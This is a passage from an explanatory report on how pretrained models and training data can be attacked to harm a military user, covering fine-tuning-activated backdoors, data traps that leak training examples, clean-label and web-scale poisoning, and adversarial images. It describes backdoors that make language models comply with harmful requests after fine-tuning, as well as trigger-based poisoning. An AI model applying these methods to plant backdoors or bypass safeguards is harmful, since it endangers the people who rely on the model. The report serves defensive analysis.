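A second test measured how often models complied with harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, an attacked model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3 per cent, about the same as the clean version. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the attacked model complied with 95 per cent. The clean version complied with 24 per cent, because ordinary fine-tuning also weakens safeguards. A third attack made models refuse at most 25 per cent of harmless requests, which would still be effective sabotage of a staff assistant.

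Fine-tuning on Alpaca did not bring out the advertising or the refusals, which Alpaca's ordinary answers directly contradict. It did bring out the attack on safeguards, after which the 3-billion-parameter model complied with 56 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 11 per cent for the clean version. The advertising attack also depended heavily on the user's settings. Gloaguen and colleagues call it robust, but with medical data its average success rate on the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 44 per cent under the standard settings to 9 per cent when the user trained a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model, 5 per cent with a step size one fifth as large, and below 1 per cent with a step size twice as large. They respond that an attacker who publishes a model to thousands of users only needs it to work on some of them. This applies less to an attacker interested in one particular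 army, who has less room for failure.

Rehearsing on data similar to the user's made the attack weaker. The success rate was 2 per cent when the attacker rehearsed on the medical questions that the user later trained on, and 40 per cent when the attacker rehearsed on general instructions. Users therefore gain little protection against this attack by keeping their training data secret.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested no model above 3 billion parameters, because the rehearsal takes so much computing power. *All-in-One* (2026) provides unintended evidence from a model with 8 billion. Its attack targets other changes that users make to a language model, but fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, also triggered the backdoor. The attack's success rate was 93 per cent after 100 steps and 95 per cent after 400. When the model was fine-tuned on programming data instead, the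 rate never exceeded 14 per cent in the first 200 steps and was zero by step 400. Nobody yet knows which kinds of data trigger such an attack.

### Image models: the hibernated backdoor and Poison-then-Hide

The idea appeared earlier in image recognition, where Ning and colleagues introduced the hibernated backdoor in 2022. According to *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), the attacker aligns the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor, so that learning the clean task also strengthens the backdoor. The attacker relies on the user's task being similar to the pretraining task.

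Jin and colleagues wanted an attack that would survive a change of task and the retraining of every layer. The attacker has to anticipate the kind of task and one of the user's classes, and to collect some pictures of that kind. They then work in three stages:

- They fine-tune several copies of the clean model and search for a trigger that fools the copies but not the original.
- They train the model on the user's likely task and on the backdoor together.
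- They train it again to stop responding to the trigger, while keeping its other parameters close to where they were.

The last stage suppresses the backdoor without erasing it, and the user's fine-tuning undoes the suppression. Jin and colleagues say their theory does not explain why. In their experiments, the backdoor came back more often when the model had learned the user's likely task better in the second stage. A backdoor that shares features with a useful skill is probably harder for clean training to overwrite.

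They re-tested the hibernated backdoor and FAB, which they adapted to images, and compared both with their own attack. Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after the user fine-tuned the whole model on clean images.

| Attack | House numbers, ResNet-18 (%) | Overhead scenes, ResNet-50 (%) | Overhead scenes, CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibernated backdoor | 12 → 54 | 7 → 12 | 2 → 2 |
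| FAB, adapted to images | 100 → 52 | 97 → 22 | 100 → 2 |
| Poison-then-Hide | 7 → 54 | 0 → 87 | 6 → 60 |

The overhead scenes, from a public collection of 45 classes called RESISC, are the closest of these to military reconnaissance. The attacker's chosen answer was "parking lot". After fine-tuning, the attacked ResNet-50 classified 93 per cent of clean pictures correctly. On house numbers, the older hibernated backdoor did as well as the new attack even though the network had been pretrained on pictures of objects, so that backdoor may depend less on similar tasks than Jin and colleagues suggest. FAB was plainly visible before fine-tuning in all three columns, so the adapted version did not stay hidden as FAB does in language models. A rival team made these versions of the hibernated backdoor and FAB, and the original designers might have got better results.

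The zero in the table is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. Before fine-tuning, the hidden ResNet-50 classified only 2 per cent of the overhead scenes correctly, about the same as guessing among 45 classes. Because it could not yet do the task, its failure to output "parking lot" is little evidence of how a working classifier would respond. A more demanding test on arrival would be to freeze the extractor, quickly train a last layer on the army's classes and then try suspected triggers. This involves a small amount of fine-tuning, which might expose the backdoor.

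The attack carried over to a second collection of overhead pictures that the attacker had not used. There the trigger made ResNet-50 classify 87 per cent of pictures of other scenes as "parking lot", compared with 18 per cent for FAB and 12 per cent for the hibernated backdoor. The attack did not carry over from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, where the rate fell from 45 per cent to almost zero despite the ten classes being the same. It also failed when the user's data contained all the pictures that the attacker had poisoned, but with correct labels. Such an overlap is unlikely to protect an army that trains on its own secret pictures.

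A large amount of clean data did not help either. A user with about 200 times as many pictures as the attacker still had a success rate of 55 per cent on house numbers. A single trial with LoRA gave the same figure.

The trigger limits the military threat. It is a faint pattern over the whole picture that changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, and Jin and colleagues added it digitally. An enemy cannot paint such a pattern on a roof, so they would have to alter the picture between the camera and the classifier, or design a physical trigger that survives the same three stages.

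### Pretrained models that record the user's data

A tampered model can also harm the army by leaking its fine-tuning data, even if the model makes no mistakes. In a privacy backdoor, the attacker prepares the pretrained model so that fine-tuning copies individual training examples into its parameters, and later recovers them from the finished model. Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed how to do this in *Privacy Backdoors*, using units they call data traps.

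A trap is one unit in an early layer, with output max(0, w · x + b), where x is the input and w and b are the unit's weights and offset. The attacker sets w and b so that very few inputs switch the unit on. When one does, a training step changes the weights by −η × d × x and the offset by −η × d, where η is the step size and d is the rate at which the loss rises with the unit's output. Dividing the change in the weights by the change in the offset gives x, the training example.

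If a picture has three pixels of brightness 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and η × d is 10, the weights change by −2, −8 and −5, and the offset by −10. The attacker kept a copy of the original values, so they can subtract them from the new ones and divide each weight's change by the offset's change to recover the picture.

The trap must then stay shut for the rest of training, or later pictures would blur the first. The same update keeps it shut, because for any new picture x′ it lowers the sum inside the unit by 10 × (x · x′ + 1), which is at least 10 since brightness is never negative. This works only if d is large and positive, which the attacker arranges by connecting the trap to the output so strongly that it pushes the model towards an arbitrary class. If that class is the right one, d is negative and the trap opens further. With C classes, the chance of this is about 1 in C.

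Feng and Tramèr built traps into two widely used public models, the image model ViT and the language model BERT. They recovered dozens of training examples, including recognisable greyscale pictures and nearly perfect sentences. The image model reached 83 per cent accuracy on its new task, although the traps had reduced this somewhat. These results come from training runs that did not break down. Feng and Tramèr generally used fewer traps than there were classes, because a trap that fails to shut can ruin the whole model. With the army's five classes, each trap would fail one time in five, so an attacker could safely plant only a few.

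These attacks require the user to fine-tune every layer and the attacker to obtain the fine-tuned parameters. Feng and Tramèr also recovered pictures using only queries, fewer than 10,000 of them, but only from a small, simple network. A separate paper with the same main title, by Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), describes a more modest attack, in which the attacker already has a picture or text and queries the fine-tuned model to find out whether it was in the training data.

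For language models, query access can be enough to recover the fine-tuning data. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to repeat questions from their training data when given a particular instruction. After a user fine-tuned such a model, the same instruction made it repeat the user's questions. The team recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 questions word for word, and 94.9 per cent when it knew their opening words. The attack relies on a common default setting, under which the model learns to predict the user's questions as well as the answers. Training the model to predict only the answers would remove that condition.

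*From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a privacy backdoor for federated fine-tuning, in which several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. The backdoor still works when LoRA adapters are used in most of the network, but not when they are used in the layer that memorises the data. *MineGrad* (2026), part-funded by the US Defense Department's research office, recovers fine-tuning data by tampering with both the pretrained model and the LoRA modules. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) reports that traps in the weights have trouble capturing rare random strings such as passwords. Its attack is instead hidden in the program code distributed with a model.

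### What classified imagery could leak

If the army fine-tuned a trapped model on classified pictures, the finished file could contain some of them. Even a few coarse images could reveal which site a drone had watched or how good its camera was. The army would have to protect the file as carefully as the pictures, including any copy given to an ally or loaded onto a drone that may crash behind enemy lines. This makes Ukraine's encryption of its guidance software more important, because it also protects the training data.

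The attacker still needs access to the finished model. If a classifier stays on a closed network, an outsider cannot see its parameters or send it queries. An assistant with thousands of users is more exposed, since any of them could type the instruction.

### Differentially private fine-tuning

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can influence the model. The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each example, shrinks any that exceed a set length, and adds random noise to their sum. The privacy budget, ε, measures the protection. Adding or removing one training example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. That factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 3,000 when ε is 8.

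Developers often accept privacy budgets as loose as ε = 8 because they expect a real attacker to learn much less than the worst case allows. Feng and Tramèr showed that this expectation is wrong if the attacker supplied the pretrained model. They prepared an image network in which only one target picture strongly activated a particular unit. Nearly all of that picture's permitted influence then fell on weights that the attacker knew to check, and the measured leakage came close to the theoretical limit. The privacy guarantee still held, since it does not depend on the starting weights, but at ε = 8 it ensures very little protection.

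So differential privacy counters the threat only when ε is small, which means more noise and lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced leakage from their language models but often made them substantially less useful. The army's classifier would probably lose a lot of accuracy, because hiding one picture takes as much noise in a set of 2,000 as in a set of a million, and the smaller set provides a much weaker signal. The army would have to measure the loss on its own data. The guarantee also applies to single pictures, so it weakens in proportion to the number of frames showing the same base. With ε at 1, ten such frames together get only the protection that one picture would get with ε at 10.

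### Testing again after fine-tuning

If an army approves a parent model once and then lets its units adapt it, it has not tested the models those units will use. Each fine-tuned version needs its own check, in addition to the one on arrival. For attacks like FAB, this takes fairly little compute because the planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that users could also bring it out early by adding noise to the parameters. The check must cover more than the task the model was trained for, because a unit that tests its medical assistant only on medical questions may miss other changes in its behaviour.

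A hidden trigger is harder to find. The ResNet-50 that classified 87 per cent of triggered scenes as a parking lot would have shown no fault in an accuracy test on clean pictures, even after fine-tuning.

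## Poisoned training data

An attacker who never touches a model can still poison the data that someone else uses to train it. Lowering the model's overall accuracy takes many poisoned examples. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 experiment in which an attacker who could change 3 per cent of the training set lowered accuracy by 11 per cent, even against strong defences. In the army's set of 2,000 pictures, 3 per cent is 60, and an 11 per cent drop in accuracy would show up in the engineers' test. An attacker who wants one particular mistake can cause it with far fewer poisoned examples and leave accuracy on clean data almost unchanged.

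### Who can reach the data

The army's vehicle classifier learns from two datasets. The developer of the public parent model gathered the pretraining data, largely from the web, and the army may never see it. The army assembles the much smaller fine-tuning dataset itself.

Anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of getting text into a model's pretraining data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to improve that chance. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, so a stranger who buys an expired domain can change what later users of the list download. Others include snapshots of volunteer-written sites such as Wikipedia, and an attacker can time an edit so that the snapshot includes it. The paper estimates that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public dataset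 for training language models.

Poisoned training data matters to armed forces that use commercial language models, as the Pentagon does through its GenAI.mil platform. ExecutiveGov reports an apparent poisoning attempt in which a pro-Russian group of websites called the Pravda network tried to get AI models to repeat its propaganda. Researchers later found popular chatbots citing sites linked to the network. These citations do not prove that the network got into any training data, because a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page it was never trained on.

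Fewer people can tamper with the fine-tuning set than with pre-training data. They are mainly insiders, labelling contractors and anyone whose public photographs the army collects. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an adversary could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied how feasible this is less than they have studied the feasibility of poisoning web data.

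A labelling contractor can poison the training data by labelling a tank as a car. Someone who only posts photographs online doesn't control the labels, because the army's labellers assign them, and so needs an attack that works even when every label is correct.

### Correct labels, wrong lesson

Shafahi and colleagues devised such a clean-label attack, called feature collision. The attacker chooses a target t, a picture that the finished model should get wrong, and a base b, a picture from the class that the model should give instead. If the aim is to have one picture of a tank labelled "civilian car", t is that picture and b is any picture of a car. The attacker then looks for a third picture, x, that minimises

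‖g(x) − g(t)‖² + β × ‖x − b‖²

where g is the feature extractor. The first term is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the tank. The second is the squared distance between the pixels of x and those of the car, and the weight β sets how closely x must resemble the car. The result looks like a car to a person and like the tank to the last layer of the network.

In the simplified extractor with two features, suppose the target tank lies at (1.5, 3.5) and the base car at (5, 1). The unaltered car scores 18.5 on the first term and zero on the second. After many small changes to its pixels, its features are (1.6, 3.4), so the first term drops to 0.02. If the squared distance between the original and altered pixels is 4 and β is 0.05, the second term is 0.20 and the total is 0.22.

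The army's labeller sees a car and correctly labels it "civilian car". The engineers then train the last layer to assign that label to the point (1.6, 3.4). The target tank's point is so close that the tank will probably get the same label, even though nobody has altered its picture.

With only two features, the other tanks around that point would outweigh a single odd car. The real extractor has 2,048 features and the army has only about 2,000 pictures, so the last layer can fit every training picture, including the attacker's, with little change to how it classifies other pictures. Shafahi and colleagues explain their results this way, but warn that the attack will not always work so well. The shortage of data that leads armies to use transfer learning therefore also helps this attacker.

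Freezing the extractor also helps the attacker, because the features of x then stay close to those of t throughout training. The attacker needs to know which parent model the army uses, but doesn't need to see any of the army's pictures.

### The published success rates

Shafahi and colleagues tested both methods of transfer learning. For the frozen extractor, they trained a new last layer for Inception-v3, a public image network, on 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned picture. They repeated this 1,099 times, each time with a different target. For the method that trains every layer, they used a smaller network and CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures in ten classes.

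| | Frozen extractor | Every layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Dogs or fish | Ten classes, with a bird to be labelled "dog" |
| Poisoned pictures | 1 | 50 |
| Attack success rate | 100% | About 60% |
| Movement of the last layer's boundary | 23 degrees on average | A fraction of a degree |

With the frozen extractor, accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5 per cent. The attack still worked every time when the team limited the change in each colour value to 2 steps out of 255. When they added cats as a third class, it also succeeded against all 100 targets they tried.

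A single poisoned picture failed when training could change every layer of the network. Training the early layers on the picture with the label "car" corrects the weakness that made it resemble the target, a tank. Its features then move back among those of other cars, while the target's stay with those of other tanks. To prevent this, the researchers overlaid the target at 30 per cent opacity on each of 50 different base pictures. The network then had difficulty distinguishing the poisoned pictures from the target and wrongly gave the target the same label.

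The two success rates come from different networks and different pictures, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of freezing. The failure of the single poisoned picture is better evidence of that effect, because the team saw its features move back. The 60 per cent rate comes from 30 trials. For another pair of classes, the rate was 53 per cent with random targets and 70 per cent with targets that the network already classified with low confidence.

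Fifty poisoned pictures would make up one in eight of the army's 400 car pictures. The faint image of a tank is also easier to miss in a picture 32 pixels wide than in a detailed aerial photograph. Full fine-tuning therefore gives the army real protection against this attack, although it also lets data traps work.

An attacker who does not know the parent model has a harder task, because different extractors produce different features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes how to design poisoned pictures against several networks at once, in the hope that they will also work on an unknown one.

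The need for a target picture is probably the main limit on the military use of feature collision, as it is for the model-reuse attack. The attacker must have the target picture t, or one very like it, before the army trains its model. A fixed installation that a satellite photographs repeatedly from similar angles would be a more predictable target than a moving tank. An attacker who wants to hide any tank on any day has to poison the data to plant a backdoor that responds to a trigger.

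### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned documents. Researchers had long described poisoning by the share that the attacker controls, which implied that large language models should be safe, because even 0.1 per cent of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

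They trained language models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models in all.

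Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of unlikely tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. The text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50.

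By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed in all of them with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's, so the amount of clean text made little difference. The Wikipedia estimate of 0.27 per cent of a dataset is more than a thousand times the share that was enough for the largest model.

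The team then tested a backdoor with a different behaviour on Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. A trigger of three invented Latin-sounding words made the model switch from English to German. Again, the backdoor's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. The model needed more poisoned examples when the team packed many of them into the same training step, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate steps.

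**Further training on clean text.** Souly and colleagues continued training the Pythia model on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, or roughly 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate slowly declined from nearly 100 per cent. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no conclusion about why.

In a separate run, training on clean data also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor, but further clean training quickly stopped this. An inspector testing similar phrases would then have been less likely to notice the backdoor.

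The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate. The result was similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. An army that found a few suspicious examples in its data could not make its model safe by adding more clean ones.

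In its account of the study, Anthropic says it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safeguards. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so the study does not establish what ExecutiveGov told its defence readers, that 250 documents are enough for a model "of any size".

Souly and colleagues also did not show that a backdoor from the web would reach a finished product. After pretraining, developers train a language model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The team says it did not test a realistic version of this training, and the backdoors did not survive its smaller tests. Yiming Zhang and others reported in 2024 that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived such training, but that backdoors for bypassing safeguards mostly did not. An attacker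 who poisons web pages to reach an army's assistant would need the backdoor to survive both the developer's later training and the army's own.

### Ten examples and under 100 dollars

Poisoning the fine-tuning stage avoids some of that uncertainty, because less training follows. In 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep, demonstrated such an attack on an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends, which drew on a report in The Register, she first fine-tuned the model to swap its JavaScript coding conventions, even when a user told it not to. She then tried a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than 100 dollars.

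Her demonstration shows that this can happen. A controlled study changes one factor at a time and repeats each test, so it can also show how often an attack works and what it depends on. Souly and colleagues compared three numbers of documents, and their finding that 250 were enough is informative because 100 were not. The Digital Trends account doesn't give the success rate, the number of runs or the number of clean examples used alongside the ten poisoned ones, so readers can't tell whether three examples would have been enough, or whether ten would still work among the thousands in a real fine-tuning set.

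Digital Trends also reports that larger models were easier to compromise, which agrees with earlier research cited by Souly and colleagues. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss the same threat to coding assistants in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security article that describes how poisoned datasets and model files can let an attacker run commands on a victim's machine.

Paxton-Fear did the fine-tuning herself, so she was in the position of someone who publishes a tampered model. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, flyingpenguin's reply to a post by Paxton-Fear's employer, objects that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new digital fingerprint, and that people who use the original release are unaffected. This is right about tampered copies, but checking the fingerprint does not help an army whose own fine-tuning set contains the ten examples, because the army produces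 the altered file itself and expects it to differ from the original.

Semgrep's post *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is weak reassurance, because the post also argues that nobody can reliably detect a backdoor in such a model.

### Data that an armed force curates itself

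Poisoning a dataset that the army collects and labels itself is much harder than posting a web page. The attacker has to get pictures past the people who choose them and guess the parent model, without seeing whether the army used the pictures or how the finished classifier behaves. Resizing or compressing a picture may also spoil pixel changes as fine as those in a feature collision. Anthropic similarly argues that attackers who target language models are held back mainly by access to the data and much less by the number of examples they need.

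A small dataset also allows a thorough check. At one minute per picture, one person could look through all 2,000 in about 33 hours, and a second labeller working independently would catch most false labels. Neither would catch a feature collision, since the picture looks like a car and is labelled "car". The engineers would have to compare features, as *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposes, and look for a "car" whose nearest neighbours are tanks.

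People cannot reliably check a collection as large as Ukraine's by eye. Suppose an attacker has slipped 50 pictures into a million, and inspectors examine a random 10,000. The chance that they see none of the 50 is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent. If the number of poisoned pictures matters more than their share of the collection, which Souly and colleagues did not test, the other 999,950 would do little to weaken the attack. Automatic screening can cover the whole collection, but it may not be enough either. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that its attack on language models defeats even unrealistically strong defences applied to the dataset.

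The army can limit outsiders' influence by recording the source of every picture, as US government guidance on data security recommends, and by training a version of the model without the public photographs to see whether its answers differ. The army has less control over what the enemy puts in front of the camera, even when its own drones take every picture.

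## Adversarial inputs prepared on the public pretrained model

An enemy who has the public model from which the army built its vehicle classifier can use it to prepare images that fool the classifier. The attack exploits errors that the two models share, so clean model files, untampered training pictures and correct labels do not prevent it.

### Matching features at a frozen layer

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, assumed an attacker who has a full copy of the parent model and knows which of its layers the victim froze. The attacker doesn't know the fine-tuned parameters or the victim's training pictures. They start from a source picture x, such as a tank, and a target picture t from the class that the classifier should report, such as a car. If g_K is the output of the parent's first K layers, the attacker looks for an altered picture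 x′ that minimises

‖g_K(x′) − g_K(t)‖, subject to d(x′, x) < P

The first expression is the distance between the features of the altered tank and those of the car. The function d measures how different the altered tank looks from the original, and P is the largest difference allowed. Feature collision has nearly the same objective, but it poisons the training pictures, whereas this attack alters the picture that the finished classifier receives.

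Wang and colleagues measured d with DSSIM, a score that compares brightness, contrast and local structure. It is 0 for identical pictures and at most 1. They set P between 0.003 and 0.01, depending on the task, because they could not see the changes at those values. Preparing one picture took about two minutes on one graphics card.

In the simplified two-feature extractor, tanks and cars are 5 apart. If the army froze the extractor and the attacker's changes move a tank's features to within 0.42 of the cars' features, almost any last layer will classify the tank as a car, as with a latent backdoor.

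### What happens when developers retrain more layers

Wang and colleagues built four classifiers and trained each with the method that gave it the highest clean accuracy. They then attacked each one with 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of source and target pictures. In the table, "chosen class" means the classifier gave the answer the attacker wanted, and "any error" means it gave any wrong answer.

| Task | Parent model | Layers trained | Clean accuracy (%) | Success, chosen class (%) | Success, any error (%) |
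|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | VGG-Face | Last of 16 | 98.6 | 92.6 | 100 |
| Irises of 1,000 people | VGG16 | Last of 16 | 88.3 | 95.9 | 100 |
| 43 kinds of traffic sign | VGG16 | Last 6 of 16 | 96.2 | 43.7 | 95.4 |
| 102 kinds of flower | ResNet-50 | All 50 | 95.6 | 1.1 | 37.3 |

The attack nearly always made the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer when the developer had trained only the last layer, and almost never when the developer had trained every layer. But the four classifiers also differ in task, parent model and number of training pictures, so the table does not isolate the effect of retraining. The 100 per cent for irises in the last column means little, because that classifier made errors on almost any slightly noisy picture.

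Another test by Wang and colleagues weakens the pattern. They followed the tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, to train a classifier to tell ants from bees. The attack succeeded in 88.0 per cent of attempts when they froze the extractor and in 87.4 per cent when they fine-tuned every layer. They think fine-tuning made little difference because the tutorial's training is short and uses small steps, so the parameters hardly change. The attack was also easier than the one on the flower classifier, because with only two classes any error gives the attacker the chosen answer. Still, the result suggests that an army that fine-tunes every layer can remain almost as exposed as if it had frozen the extractor, if training barely changes the features.

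If fine-tuning moves the features of any picture by at most s, an altered tank that was 0.42 from the car before fine-tuning is at most 0.42 + 2s from it afterwards, because each of the two pictures can move by s. When s is 0.5, the distance is at most 1.42, which is still small compared with the distance of 5 between tanks and cars. When s is 3, the limit is 6.42, so the bound no longer guarantees that the altered tank stays close to the car. The attack may still work, since fine-tuning could move both pictures in the same direction.

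The attacker also has to pick the right layer. When Wang and colleagues attacked the face classifier, it gave their chosen answer in more than 88 per cent of attempts if they targeted layer 13 or deeper, but in only 1.2 per cent if they targeted layer 10. Early layers respond to lines and edges, which are hard to imitate without visibly changing the picture. Against the traffic sign classifier, the attack succeeded most often at layer 10, the last layer the developer had frozen.

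Retraining more layers takes data that an army may not have. When Wang and colleagues cut the face classifier's training set from 90 pictures per person to 50, training two extra layers lowered clean accuracy to 19.1 per cent, but training only the last layer kept it at 97.7 per cent. The army is better placed with 400 pictures per class, but its engineers would have to measure where accuracy starts to fall.

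### An attack that needs no target picture

Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, removed the need for a target picture. Their attacker knows only the parent model, not which classes the victim added. The attacker makes a picture in which one feature has a very large value and the others are close to zero.

This works because the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds up the results to give each class a total. A formula called softmax then turns the totals into probabilities, based on the differences between them. Suppose the only classes are "tank" and "truck", and the one active feature has a weight of 0.02 for "tank" and 0.01 for "truck". If the feature's value is 1,000, the totals are 20 and 10, and softmax gives "tank" a probability of 99.995 per cent. If the value is 50, the totals are 1 and 0.5, and the probability is only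 62 per cent.

Rezaei and Liu tested the attack on a face recogniser for five people, built from VGG-Face with its feature extractor frozen. The recogniser named one of the five with at least 99 per cent confidence for 88 per cent of the crafted pictures, compared with 13 per cent of pictures of strangers. The attacker cannot choose whom the recogniser names. It took 48 crafted pictures on average to make it name all five people at least once, and 413 when there were 20 people.

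The attack is suited to getting past a face lock, where a match with any accepted person is enough. It would not disguise a tank, because the crafted picture does not have to resemble anything. An enemy who could feed pictures into the army's system might use it to create false alarms. Engineers could catch the attack fairly easily by checking the size of the features. The largest value Rezaei and Liu saw for a natural face was 47, and when they limited the feature values of their crafted pictures to 50, almost none worked. A threshold that low may also reject some genuine pictures.

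### Related and unrelated models

Ordinary transfer attacks do not require the attacker's and victim's models to share a parent model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker trains a substitute model on the victim model's outputs and then makes adversarial inputs on the substitute. After 800 queries, these inputs fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon 96 per cent of the time and one hosted by Google 89 per cent. When the victim's parent model is public, the attacker can use it as the substitute without querying the victim.

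Access to the parent model helps an attacker only if the attack targets the parent's features. Wang and colleagues also tried a standard attack on the parents' final classifications, and fewer than 0.3 per cent of the resulting pictures fooled the fine-tuned models. Such an attack pushes a picture just across the boundary between two of the parent's classes. The fine-tuned model has different classes and boundaries but keeps much the same features.

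Unrelated models can also share an error if they have learned similar features from similar pictures, but there is no guarantee that they have. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both cases in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*. They trained a second network, called a generator, to alter each picture in its own way so that every picture would have the features of one image the attacker chose. They attacked small feature extractors that had been pretrained on CIFAR-10 by different methods.

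The team first fine-tuned six of these extractors together with a new last layer, then attacked the fine-tuned versions using the original public ones. The attack produced the chosen answer in more than 99 per cent of cases on average for five of the six, and in 84 per cent for the sixth. The team then tested changes made on one extractor against the others. The success rate ranged from 4 to nearly 100 per cent. Excluding the extractor that the generator had trained on, the average was between 56 and 81 per cent, depending on which extractor that was.

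Sharing a pretrained model therefore made the attack more reliable, although the two tests used different sets of pictures and the size of the gap is uncertain. Both sets of figures are probably higher than an attacker could expect elsewhere. Nine of the ten classes in the fine-tuning data also occur in CIFAR-10, so the extractors had little new to learn. The "other" extractors also had the same architecture and pretraining pictures as the source, so they were more similar to it than two models picked at random would be to each other.

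Lei and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a public model trained on pictures paired with text, and got the answer they wanted in 68 to 100 per cent of cases across nine combinations of the attacker's and the user's data. They did not include CLIP in their test of fine-tuned models.

*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026), a study of recordings of brain activity (EEG), reports less favourable results for the attacker. The researchers built private classifiers from public EEG models and attacked them without sending them any queries. Their attacker has 20 labelled recordings per class from the same kind of task and uses the public model to compute the average features of each class. The attacker then alters a recording so that its features move away from its own class's average and towards those of the other classes.

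Across three general-purpose public models and three tasks, the attack lowered accuracy by an average of 31.8 percentage points when the developer had frozen the extractor and 14.0 points when they had fine-tuned the whole model. Each pair of classifiers shared a parent model and a task, so this comparison is better controlled than the one between faces and flowers. After full fine-tuning, the drop ranged from 3 to 45 points. In one of the worst cases, the attack lowered accuracy from 86 to 45 per cent, but random noise of the same size alone lowered it to 71 per cent.

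The attacker's 20 recordings per class came from the same collection as the victim's data, but not from the part the victim trained on. For one task, Cong and colleagues instead used 74 recordings per class from one person in a different dataset, which was made with another recording system. The attack then lowered accuracy by 16.7 points on average. An enemy could similarly use its own photographs of tanks and cars.

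### From altered pixels to paint

In all the experiments on related models above, researchers changed the input digitally. An enemy army usually has to change the vehicle itself, with a printed sheet, a panel or paint, and it can't alter the road or the trees around it.

The enemy also doesn't know which picture the drone will take. A digital attacker can fit the change to one picture, but paint has to work for many distances, angles and kinds of light. The usual method is to simulate these conditions and improve the pattern's average result. If p is the pattern and r(x, p) is a picture of the tank wearing it under randomly chosen conditions r, the attacker minimises

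the average over r of ‖g(r(x, p)) − g(t)‖

Researchers call this expectation over transformation. It tends to produce bolder patterns, since faint detail is lost when the view changes. A pattern that works acceptably from every viewpoint is usually weaker from any one of them than a pattern made for that viewpoint alone.

When Lei and colleagues replaced the changes tailored to each picture with a single change for all pictures, their attack's average success rate fell from almost 100 per cent to 35, 76 and 9 per cent on three datasets. Paint on a tank only has to work on pictures of that tank, which resemble each other far more than pictures of different things, such as frogs and lorries, so these results probably overstate the loss for a painted tank.

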